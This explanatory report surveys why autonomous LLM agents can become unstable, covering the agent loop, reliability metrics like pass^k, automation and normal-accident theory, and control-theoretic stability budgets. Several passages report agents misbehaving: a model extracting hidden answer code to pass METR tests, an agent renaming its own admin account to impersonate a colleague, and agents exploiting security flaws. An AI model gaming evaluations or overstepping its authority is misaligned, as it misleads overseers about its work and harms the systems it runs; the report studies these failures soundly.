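# Keeping LLM agents stable: why added autonomy can reduce reliability, and how software can limit what agents do

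## What an LLM agent is, and what it means for one to be stable

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a language model that works toward a goal in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Software around the model carries out the actions, such as running a command, searching the web, editing a file or changing a customer's order. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code.

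The loop makes agents useful, but it also causes problems specific to them. A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. When an agent makes a wrong change, it has to keep working in the changed environment, with the mistake in the record it reads from, and its next action may fix the mistake or build on it. Engineers can let an agent take more steps, use more tools or act without asking, and each of these can increase what the agent achieves. Researchers disagree about whether these changes also make it less reliable, and about how to respond if so.

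### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company keeps a test environment, a copy of its systems on which engineers try out changes, and last night's backup there failed. An engineer asks a maintenance agent to find the cause and repair it. (The case is hypothetical.)

The harness, which is the software around the model, first builds a context, the text that the model will receive. It contains the engineer's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "show the last 50 lines of the backup log". The harness, not the model, runs the command, adds the output to the context and sends the longer text back to the model. The log shows a full disk, so the model's next tool call is to list the largest files, and the cycle repeats until a stop rule ends it.

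*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle normally ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, so the model's output usually determines when the work counts as finished. Many harnesses add a cruder rule, such as a maximum number of rounds.

The model keeps no state between calls, so its only information about the run is what the harness puts in the next context. That context has a maximum size, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back. When the history grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If that version omits the engineer's remark that nobody may touch the March archive, the model continues without that instruction.

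Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the loop as a state update:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = C(s_t, a_t, o_t)$$

The state at step $t$ is $s_t$. The function $c$ selects what the harness shows the model. The model, $\pi_\theta$, samples an action $a_t$ from a probability distribution over actions, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs. The observation $o_t$ is the result of the action, and $C$ is the harness's rule for incorporating it into the next state.

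Zhang and colleagues count only the context and any stored memory as state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also includes the relevant part of the environment. This broader definition is better for questions about damage, because a deleted file stays deleted whether or not the history records it. Under it, the action changes part of the state directly, and the harness updates the rest.

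### Workflows, agents and a short history

A program that calls a language model several times may be a workflow or an agent. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from the AI company Anthropic, defines workflows as systems in which code fixes the path and agents as systems in which the model directs its own process. A workflow for the failed backup might read the log, have the model sort the cause into one of four categories, run the matching repair script and start the backup again. The model makes one decision, and an engineer can list every possible run in advance. With the agent, nobody sets the order or number of steps beforehand. Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks, where they are more predictable, and agents for problems whose steps nobody can foresee. It warned that autonomy brings higher costs and "the potential for compounding errors".

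The loop in its present form dates to October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) prompted a Google model to alternate written "thoughts" with simple actions on Wikipedia (search, look up a phrase, finish). The paper limited runs to five or seven steps, depending on the question set, because more steps did not help. In one frequent failure, the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop with web browsing and file access and split a user's goal into subtasks without waiting for the user. It drew a huge following and soon had a reputation for getting stuck in repetitive loops too.

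The tasks have since grown much longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task by how long a human expert needs for it, and defines a model's horizon as the task length at which it would succeed half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

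These figures measure how difficult tasks are, not how long agents run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. The cleaner tasks may partly explain why the numbers from inside a company look lower. In the same month, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's own agents finish 46% of multi-hour research tasks without human help.

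### Capability, autonomy and authority

This report distinguishes an agent's capability, autonomy and authority, which people often group together as "autonomy". Capability is what the agent can achieve under good conditions. Autonomy is how much it decides and does without a person's approval. Authority is the set of actions that its credentials and tools allow, whether or not the task needs them.

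Codex has separate settings for authority and autonomy. Its sandbox configuration controls which folders the agent may write to and whether it can reach the network, while its approval mode determines when the agent must ask before running a command. Bolin also notes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so an agent's real authority includes everything its tools let it do, which can be more than the person who set up the sandbox believes.

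Wang and colleagues describe a task by its goal $G$, the invariants $I$ that must stay true throughout, the set of authorized actions $\mathcal{A}$, and the budget $B$. For the backup, $G$ might be a completed backup from which a test file can be restored, and $I$ would include "older backups remain intact". $\mathcal{A}$ might cover reading logs, editing the backup job's settings and restarting the job, and $B$ might be an hour. If the agent holds a key that also opens the company's live systems, its authority is wider than $\mathcal{A}$. Unless some other check intervenes, only the model's own choices then keep the agent within $\mathcal{A}$.

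In its most restricted form the maintenance agent has ten tool calls, a fixed plan and one tool for running commands in the test environment, and the engineer approves each command. The company could then widen its powers one at a time:

1. More steps: two hundred tool calls, enough to test a second and a third explanation when the first fails.
2. Replanning. The agent may give up on freeing disk space and decide to move the backup to a new disk.
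3. More tools, such as the cloud provider's console and the ticket system.
4. Wider credentials: an administrator's key that works on live systems as well as test ones.
5. Helper agents, so that one can read logs while another inspects the storage.
6. No approval. Commands run as soon as the model proposes them.

An agent's authority and autonomy can vary separately. An agent that has an administrator's key but must ask before every command has great authority and little autonomy, while an agent that runs all night in a sealed copy of the system has great autonomy and little authority.

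### Stability and reliability

An agent can be unstable without making a dramatic blunder, as in a run described by Wang and colleagues. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, over the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy it and start a server. The agent, which was using an administrator's account, opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

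Engineers of dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the candidate cause, here the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. An error is a deviation in the state, such as the false belief that Alex had received the question. A failure is a breach of what the task required. An error need not become a failure, since the agent could have noticed the error, restored the name and written to the right person. Stability is the tendency of a running agent to return toward its goal after an error or disturbance instead of moving further away.

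Zhang and colleagues offer a formal version, which borrows from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines on course. Let $\Omega^*$ be the set of states consistent with the goal, and let $V(s_t) = d(s_t, \Omega^*)$ be the distance from the current state to that set. A run is stable if

$$\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t] \le V(s_t) \quad \text{for all } t,$$

that is, if on average no step takes the agent further from where it should be.

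The inequality captures the idea of drift but fits real runs only loosely. The waiting agent arguably satisfied it for 81 turns, because its distance from the goal did not change. Engineers call this livelock, meaning continued activity without progress. To be usefully stable, an agent must also reduce the distance again after an error, whereas the inequality only requires that the distance not grow. The inequality can also be too strict, because a sound repair may begin by shutting down the backup service, which on many natural measures increases the distance from a working backup. Nobody has a general way to define $d$. Zhang and colleagues use the definition as a conceptual tool, and it is adequate for that purpose.

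Reliability describes how an agent performs over many runs. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) defines it as the consistent achievement of intended outcomes within acceptable bounds of safety, security and resource use, with failures that are known, contained and recoverable. Reliability therefore depends on both how consistently the agent succeeds and how much harm it does when it fails. Improving one can worsen the other, since an agent that stops as soon as it is unsure will do little harm but also complete few tasks.

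Stability helps reliability, but the two are not the same. A maintenance agent that clears the same full disk every Tuesday may succeed a hundred times in a row even if it can't recover when something goes wrong. It would then fail the first time someone renamed the disk.

### Why one success rate is not enough

Suppose the maintenance agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that it succeeds eight nights in a row is $0.9^8$, or about 43%, while the chance that it succeeds on at least one of those nights is $1 - 0.1^8$, or 99.999999%.

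The first quantity is pass^k ("pass hat k") and the second is pass@k, with $k = 8$ in both. For a success probability $\theta$ on a given task,

$$\text{pass}^k = \theta^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-\theta)^k.$$

Researchers had long used pass@k for code generation. It counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can run the tests and keep whichever attempt passes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed, for work such as customer service, where every customer gets one attempt. Pass^k also suits backups, because each one has to work.

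To estimate pass^k, Yao, Shinn and colleagues run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and compute $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. They then average over tasks. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example with eight successes in ten runs. The estimate of pass^8 is 1 in 45, or 2.2%, while pass@8 is 100% because every group of eight runs includes at least one success. The two measures do differ, but 2.2% is a rough estimate. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The estimator is right on average, but with ten runs and $k = 8$ it can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. Measuring consistency therefore takes many repetitions. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, uses 20 runs on each of 507 tasks.

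An agent's average success rate over many tasks doesn't show how reliably it does any one of them. In the τ-bench experiments of 2024, OpenAI's gpt-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail customer-service tasks and had a pass^8 (the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task) of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, around 2%. The agent was much more consistent than that because it nearly always passed some tasks and nearly always failed others. METR found the same pattern in GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. Someone who wants one particular job done every night therefore learns much more from testing the agent on that job repeatedly than from its average.

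Newer agents still show the gap. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, an agent built on the model GLM-5.3-Flash attempted one group of 48 tasks three times each. It got 54% of the tasks fully right at least once and 31% fully right all three times.

All of these numbers also depend on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited flaws in the test environment instead of solving the task, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR regards neither figure as robust. Wang and colleagues distinguish completion, which requires only that $G$ holds at the end, from policy-compliant completion, which also requires that every action lie in $\mathcal{A}$ and every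 invariant in $I$ hold. For example, a maintenance agent that frees disk space by deleting last month's backups completes the task only in the first sense.

### Three views

On one view, autonomy itself reduces stability, because each added step, tool or freedom creates more chances for errors to occur and spread before anybody notices. Zhang and colleagues describe, and dispute, a second view that the models cause the instability and more capable ones will learn to manage their own loops. A third view, which Nowaczyk sums up as "reliability is, first and foremost, an architectural property", is that software outside the model has to limit what the agent can do, however good the model becomes.

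## The view that added autonomy reduces stability

The case against giving agents more autonomy draws heavily on what went wrong over decades of handing decisions to machines in factories, cockpits and power stations. Research on automation mostly explains why people struggle to rescue a system once the machine has failed. The case also draws on control theory, which gives conditions under which a system that corrects its own errors will settle, and explains how a machine can fail to settle even when every strategy it uses is sound.

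### What automation leaves to people

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how this leaves operators in chemical plants and on flight decks to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge called the outcome an irony because it is the opposite of what the designer expected. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe the same idea as a solution that increases the problem.

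Taking over from a machine is hard for three reasons. First, skill fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new output level with few actions and no overshoot, while a beginner swings it back and forth around the target. Someone who has watched a machine for years may be a beginner again when it fails. Second, the operator lacks a feel for the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do so. Third, the cases that reach a person are unusual and call for more skill than average.

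An automatic controller can also hide a slowly growing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until it can compensate no further. Suppose the maintenance agent frees enough disk space every night for the backups to succeed. Nobody learns that a faulty program is filling the disk faster each week until one night the agent has nothing left that it may delete. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

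The argument is about how well people recover from failures, and it does not show that automated plants fail more often than manual ones. In one experiment that Bainbridge cites, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. As the machine takes over more of the routine work, its operators become less able to handle what remains, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. For agents, this means that failures can become more severe even as they become less frequent.

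### Complexity and coupling

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the organizational theorist Charles Perrow argued that accidents like it come from the structure of the system and that training and good equipment cannot rule them out. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, describes the two properties that lead to such accidents. A system has complex interactions when its parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, for example through shared components, feedback loops or indirect readings. It is tightly coupled when its processes cannot wait, its steps must come in a fixed order and it has little slack.

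When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anybody understands them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a department can replace an absent teacher or put off a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, so its failure may be unstoppable, but the failure is easy to understand because the dam is simple.

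Four things failed at Three Mile Island, including a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures by itself. As cooling water escaped, pressure rose in one vessel, the pressurizer, while it fell in the reactor core. The operators saw the rising pressure and cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do. This left the core without enough cooling, and over half of it melted.

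Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake after a relief valve failed. Perrow reports that the plant was running at about nine percent of capacity and that they found the failed valve before any damage occurred. The low power gave them more room for error.

The powers a company might add to its maintenance agent affect these two properties. More tools and wider credentials add interactions. With an administrator's key, for example, an agent responding to a full test disk could alter the live customer database, which it could not reach before. Removing approval tightens the coupling, because commands no longer wait for a person. On this reasoning, the danger comes from combining complexity with tight coupling. An agent that has the key but waits for approval is complex but loosely coupled, while one that runs all night in an isolated copy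 of the system is tightly coupled but has little to interact with. Companies also have some choice over how tightly coupled their systems are. In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) blamed large companies' preference for integrated software, in which a small faulty part can compromise a much larger whole, over modular software.

The theory applies to fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. *Accidents, Normal* calls normal accidents rare and says ordinary component failures are vastly more frequent. It excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which it attributes to large, avoidable mistakes. A rival theory, High Reliability Theory, holds that training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level can keep dangerous systems safe. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses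 in the US nuclear forces and found High Reliability Theory inadequate, but *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique from systems-safety research, calls Perrow's account "unnecessarily pessimistic" about what engineers can do. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because almost any safety record is compatible with accidents being inevitable but rare. It is therefore better for identifying where accidents might happen than for predicting how many there will be.

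### Agents on call

Large software services have engineers on call to respond when something breaks, even at night. The software developer Boris Tane has proposed that agents respond first, fix what they can and page a person only when they meet something new. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) applies the reasoning of automation research to that proposal.

Hochstein treats operating a service as a control problem, since the operator acts to keep the system healthy. Ashby's law, from cybernetics, holds that a controller must be more complex to handle more kinds of disturbance. Agents are complex, which is why they might be able to do the job. But that complexity also makes them harder for people to reason about, and an agent that operates a system becomes part of what people must understand when the system fails.

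Hochstein expects agents to resolve many incidents, but fears cases where the problem is too hard for them, they try anyway and make it worse, and people join only after several failed repairs. The engineers would then have to deal with the original fault and the agents' changes, and might also have to fight agents that keep retrying. This could happen because the agents have permission to act without asking, which they need in order to repair anything.

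Suppose a service has 100 incidents a year and people take an hour to fix each one, for 100 hours of disruption. Agents then take over and fix 95 of them in five minutes each. They hand over four without having made them worse, and people fix those in an hour each. The agents make the remaining incident worse, and it lasts 60 hours. Total disruption falls to about 72 hours, but the longest incident grows from one hour to 60. Whether autonomy has made the service less reliable depends on whether the company can survive a 60-hour outage.

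This is a forecast, and Hochstein describes no incident that followed the pattern. The essay's closest evidence is a 2026 OpenAI talk about security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursuing their goals did things their developers had not expected. Hochstein compares this behavior to that of a colleague who gets work done by exploiting unknown flaws in the company's own security. The talk supports the premise that agents can act in ways people would not predict, but not the whole scenario. Tane and Hochstein disagree about whether an agent can tell, before it changes anything, that it cannot handle an incident. If it can, paging a person works as Tane intends.

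### Five levels of runtime authority

Control engineers can be more exact about how added freedom reduces stability. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, model a physical system, such as a vehicle, whose controller includes an AI agent. They define the agent's runtime authority as the parts of that controller it may change while the system is running. This differs from the authority that credentials give. A thermostat acts without anyone's approval but has no runtime authority, because it cannot change its own rule.

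They distinguish five levels, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it. For the maintenance agent they might look like this:

1. Fixed policy. A script deletes temporary files whenever the disk is 90% full.
2. Adaptation and memory. The agent keeps notes and moves the 90% threshold in light of them.
3. Choice of strategy or tool. It decides whether to clear space or move the backup to another disk.
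4. Changes to the workflow, such as adding a test, dropping a check or bringing in a helper agent.
5. New goals and designs. The agent decides that the job is now to replace the backup system.

Eslami and Yu place tool use at level 3, so even a modest LLM agent is already high on the scale. The mathematics also gets harder with each level. A level 1 controller follows fixed rules. The rules change gradually at level 2 and abruptly at level 3. At level 4 the connections between components also change, and at level 5 the target can change too.

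### Why two sound strategies can fail together

Here, a controller is stable if it brings the system back to its target. An agent that chooses between two stable controllers can still be unstable, and the two controllers in Eslami and Yu's simulation show why. The system has two variables, and the second grows if left uncontrolled. Both controllers use the first variable to pull the second back, but this works under one controller only when the variables have opposite signs, and under the other only when they have the same sign.

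Either controller keeps the system stable if left alone. But just after a switch, the first variable has the wrong sign for the new controller and pushes the second variable outward until its own sign changes. If the switching is fast enough, the system behaves like the average of the two controllers, and a short calculation with the published numbers shows that this average is unstable.

The maintenance agent could do something similar. It might start moving the backup to a new disk, meet an error, return to clearing the old disk, meet another error and go back to the move. Either plan would have worked, but each time the agent switches, it leaves half-copied archives and altered settings that it must deal with under the other plan.

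To turn this into a condition, let $V$ measure the distance from the target, much as in the definition of stability by Zhang and colleagues. While the agent keeps to one strategy, $V$ shrinks at a rate of at least $\gamma$, so after time $T$ it is at most $e^{-\gamma T}$ times its starting value. Each strategy has its own version of $V$, and a state that looks good by one may look worse by another. Let $\nu$ be the largest factor by which the measured distance can jump at a switch. After $N$ switches,

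$$V(T) \le \nu^{N} e^{-\gamma T}\, V(0).$$

If the agent switches strategies on average once every $\tau_a$ units of time (the average dwell time), then $N$ is about $T/\tau_a$, and the bound shrinks only if $\gamma$ exceeds $\ln \nu / \tau_a$. The agent must therefore stay with each strategy long enough, on average, for the progress to outweigh the jumps. The bound still shrinks over time after an occasional burst of switches, as long as the average holds.

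Adaptation makes the requirement stricter. Let $\rho$ be the fastest rate at which the agent adjusts its own settings, and $L_\theta$ the sensitivity of the distance to those adjustments. The first theorem of Eslami and Yu guarantees a return to the target if $\gamma > L_\theta\rho$ and

$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L_\theta \rho}.$$

An agent that revises its settings quickly must therefore change strategy less often.

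In the simulation, $\gamma$ was 0.609 and $\nu$ was 2.2, and the predicted minimum dwell time with no adaptation was 1.30 seconds. Eslami and Yu put the observed boundary near 1.2 seconds in the text but at about 1.35 in a figure caption. A boundary of 1.2 would be consistent with the guarantee, but if it was 1.35, some systems with dwell times between 1.30 and 1.35 seconds would have been unstable despite the guarantee. They estimated the constants from the two controllers, so the agreement between prediction and observation is encouraging but does not show that the constants are true bounds.

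Designers can enforce a dwell time with hysteresis, a gap between the threshold for switching one way and the threshold for switching back. For example, a household thermostat that turns on at 19 degrees and off at 21 avoids constant clicking. Suppose a score compares two strategies, and the agent switches to the first only when the score reaches $+h$ and to the second only when it falls to $-h$. If the score changes by at most $M$ per unit of time, switches are at least $2h/M$ apart. With $\gamma = 1$, an adaptation cost of 0.2 and $\nu = 2$, the required dwell time is 0.87. If the score changes by at most 0.5 per unit of time, any $h$ above 0.22 is enough. Similarly, the maintenance agent would abandon a diagnosis only when the evidence for another was clearly stronger.

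### The stability budget

Delay also reduces stability, because the state the agent is correcting has changed by the time it acts. Someone adjusting a shower with a long pipe turns the tap too far for the same reason. Eslami and Yu add up the time an agent takes to compute an action, call tools, adapt, choose a strategy, rearrange its workflow and revise its goal. If $\bar\tau$ is the largest total and $\beta$ is the progress lost per unit of delay, the rate of progress falls by $\beta\bar\tau$. Longer reasoning before each action may improve the action, but it also adds delay and so slows progress.

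Their second theorem combines all the costs in one condition:

$$L_\theta\rho + \frac{\ln\nu_\sigma}{\tau_{a,\sigma}} + L_d\eta + \frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_{a,c}} + \beta\bar\tau < \gamma.$$

| Term | Meaning | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ | Guaranteed rate of progress while strategy, settings, workflow and goal stay fixed | How fast a chosen repair brings the backup closer to working |
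| $L_\theta\rho$ | Sensitivity to changes in settings, times their top speed | Adjusting thresholds in the middle of a repair |
| $L_d\eta$ | Sensitivity to changes in the goal or design, times their top speed | Redefining what counts as a repaired backup |
| $\beta\bar\tau$ | Cost per unit of delay, times the longest total delay | Deleting files on the basis of an old disk listing |
| $\ln\nu_\sigma/\tau_{a,\sigma}$ | Log of the worst jump when switching strategy, divided by the average time between switches | Going back and forth between clearing the disk and moving the backup |
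| $\ln\nu_c/\tau_{a,c}$ | The same for changes of workflow | Adding a helper agent or dropping a test partway through |

Suppose an agent has a fixed goal and a decay rate $\gamma$ of 1.0, and that adaptation and delay each offset 0.2 of that rate. The agent changes strategy every 2 units of time on average, and each change can double the measured distance, which offsets another $\ln 2 / 2$, or about 0.35. The total is about 0.75, which is less than $\gamma$, so the guarantee holds. If the agent also changes its workflow just as often, with the same doubling, the total rises to about 1.09, which exceeds $\gamma$, and the guarantee is lost.

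The designer can restore stability without withdrawing the new power. The total falls to 0.99 if the designer halves the amount that delay adds to it, or limits workflow changes to one every 2.8 units of time. In this theory, an agent can have more freedom if it uses that freedom slowly enough, or if something else improves. Judging each new power separately doesn't work, because powers that are harmless alone may together exceed the budget.

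Eslami and Yu ran two simulations that combined adaptation, switching and delay. In the first, the agent adapted slowly, switched every 4 seconds and had a delay of 0.03 seconds. This left a margin of 0.217 within the budget, and the system settled. In the second, the agent adapted more than twenty times as fast, switched every 0.4 seconds and had a delay of 0.2 seconds. This exceeded the budget by 4.662, and the system diverged. They conclude that the sign of the margin is a reliable early warning, but two cases so far from the boundary cannot establish that, because almost any sensible measure would have distinguished them.

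### Where the budget stops applying

The condition guarantees that an agent will settle, provided the constants are right, but an agent that violates it may settle anyway. Eslami and Yu call the result conservative for this reason. In the worked example, the designer can therefore no longer prove that the agent is stable, but the agent may be as stable as before.

The model also leaves out any benefit of giving the agent authority. Eslami and Yu treat every adjustment the agent makes to its own settings as the largest possible push away from the target. This is standard practice for a worst-case guarantee, but it means that the loss of stability from added authority is partly an assumption of the model. They also assume that each strategy would succeed if the agent kept to it. If the maintenance agent is trying to clear space on a physically broken disk, only switching strategies can help.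 The theorem does not cover such cases, which are the main reason to let an agent replan.

Nobody yet knows how to measure $L_\theta$, $L_d$ or $\beta$ for an LLM, and Eslami and Yu say that even bounding them may be hard. Nobody can define $V$ for most software tasks either. The "agent" in their simulations was a simple rule that switched controllers according to the value of one variable, not a language model, and they left the ambiguity of language for later work. If helper agents are added, different agents may control different terms, and none of them alone could check the total.

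A set of hypotheses carries over to LLM agents. One is that frequent changes of plan, stale observations and shifting goals do more damage together than separately. Engineers can test this without knowing any of the constants.

### Loops made only of text

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) tried to observe a language model's dynamics directly, without tools or an environment. Tacheny gave a model a sentence with an instruction, fed the answer back in with the same instruction, and repeated this 50 times. A second program turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which Tacheny used to measure the similarity between sentences on a scale adjusted to match human judgments. A loop could converge on one region of meaning, cycle among several, or wander without settling.

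Both runs started from a sentence about the power of music to connect people "across cultures and generations". In one run, the model had to make the sentence slightly more fluent and keep its meaning exactly. Each version stayed close to the one before, with similarities between 0.82 and 0.95, and the loop settled. In the other run, the model had to summarize the sentence and then completely negate its main idea. Similarities between successive sentences were mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2, and no stable region appeared. No run produced a cycle.

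Both runs used the same model, so repetition alone did not determine whether it drifted. This counts against the simplest version of the view, that every extra step makes a loop less stable. But the instructions partly determined the result, because telling the model to negate everything at each step amounts to telling it not to settle. Tacheny used one small model (an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) and one starting sentence, so the experiment shows that both behaviours are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

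The run that settled still changed the sentence's meaning, despite the instruction to keep it exactly. Similarity to the original fell to about 0.75 and stayed there. By the fiftieth version, "generations" had become "time zones", and the sentence had gained a claim about shared emotional experience. An agent can likewise settle into a steady state that is not its goal, as the agent that waited for 81 turns did. Both the loop and that agent would have counted as stable if judged only by how much their output changed from step to step.

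### How close to the controls

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model helps run robots, vehicles, power grids and communication networks. In most of them, the model supervises by setting targets and limits every few seconds or minutes, while a conventional controller with proven stability handles the fast control of the machinery.

This arrangement lets engineers reuse existing theory. They can treat the model's response time as a delay, a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its last settings, and a plausible but wrong answer as a disturbance. If the inner controller can tolerate disturbances up to some size, and the model's errors stay within that limit, the system should remain near its target, at a distance that grows with the size of the errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this a design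 template, not a theorem, because the condition on the model's errors is the one nobody can yet meet. Models can be confident when they are wrong, so their stated confidence does not bound the error.

Their main finding is that guarantees weaken as the model controls the machine more directly. LLM4PLC uses a model to write code for industrial controllers, and engineers can verify the code before it runs. In SayCan, a model plans a robot's tasks, and a separate learned function allows only steps the robot can carry out. RT-2 produces the robot's movements itself and has essentially no formal guarantee.

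The view predicts this pattern, but the pattern describes only what engineers have proved. Du and Chan do not compare how often the three kinds of system fail, and formal stability analysis is almost absent in the field they survey. The maintenance agent is in a weaker position than most of these systems because office software seldom has a proven inner controller to fall back on. A database that rejects half-finished changes is perhaps the closest thing to one. Du and Chan say the supervisory arrangement reflects what can be proved today and is not a permanent barrier. They think a model could move closer to the controls if it were fast enough, a certified filter checked its actions, and somebody could put a limit on its errors.

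## The view that more capable models will make agents reliable

Du and Chan would give a language model more control once someone could put a limit on its errors. People who hold the capability view expect better models to make those errors rare. They think most of an agent's unreliability comes from a model that is not yet good enough, so they expect elaborate restrictions on agents to become obsolete as models improve.

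Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue for the first of these claims. They trace failures on long but simple tasks to mistakes in carrying out a plan rather than an inability to reason, and they report "massive benefits of scaling model size and sequential test-time compute". Sequential test-time compute means letting a model work through a problem in writing before it answers. Companies that build agents report similar gains from experience. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described the agents its researchers use as "handling increasingly complex tasks, and succeeding at them more often". The claim about restrictions needs a separate argument.

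### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened before, and never repairs an error, so that one wrong step ruins the task. It completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. To find the longest task it can complete with probability $s$, set $p^t = s$ and take logarithms:

$$H_s(p) = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

This is the horizon formula of Sinha and colleagues, with length measured in steps.

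| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% removes nine errors in ten and makes the horizon ten times longer, though the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Each time developers halve the error rate, the horizon doubles. Accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% give 50% horizons of 69, 138 and 277 steps, although each gain in accuracy is half the size of the last. The paper's title calls this an illusion because progress can seem to be slowing on short tasks while the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially.

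The same table also supports a sceptical view, because a company that needs 99% of runs to succeed can trust the agent with 99.9% accuracy for only about ten steps. Under these assumptions, the 99% horizon stays at about 1/69 of the 50% horizon however good the model gets.

Neither assumption holds for real agents, and the two bias the formula in opposite directions. The formula can underestimate reliability because an agent that repairs nine of every ten errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. It overestimates reliability if accuracy falls during a run. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy did fall, partly because models that see their own earlier mistakes make more of them.

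### Size helps even when the task is trivial

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, it received one word and had to look up the number and add it to a running total. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

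All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had lost the correct total in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge or planning. This is good evidence that greater capability also makes models more consistent.

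Written thinking made a bigger difference. In a version of the test where a model had to do many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without thinking, while R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100. GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. An agent's work is less uniform than adding numbers, and its actions can delete files, so these figures do not carry over to the maintenance agent, though the ranking might.

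### Why restrictions might age badly

A cap of five or seven steps did not harm the 2022 ReAct agents, but it would make Codex useless because Codex makes hundreds of tool calls. The computer scientist Rich Sutton made this point more generally in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that building researchers' own knowledge into an AI system helps at first, but general methods using more computation eventually do better.

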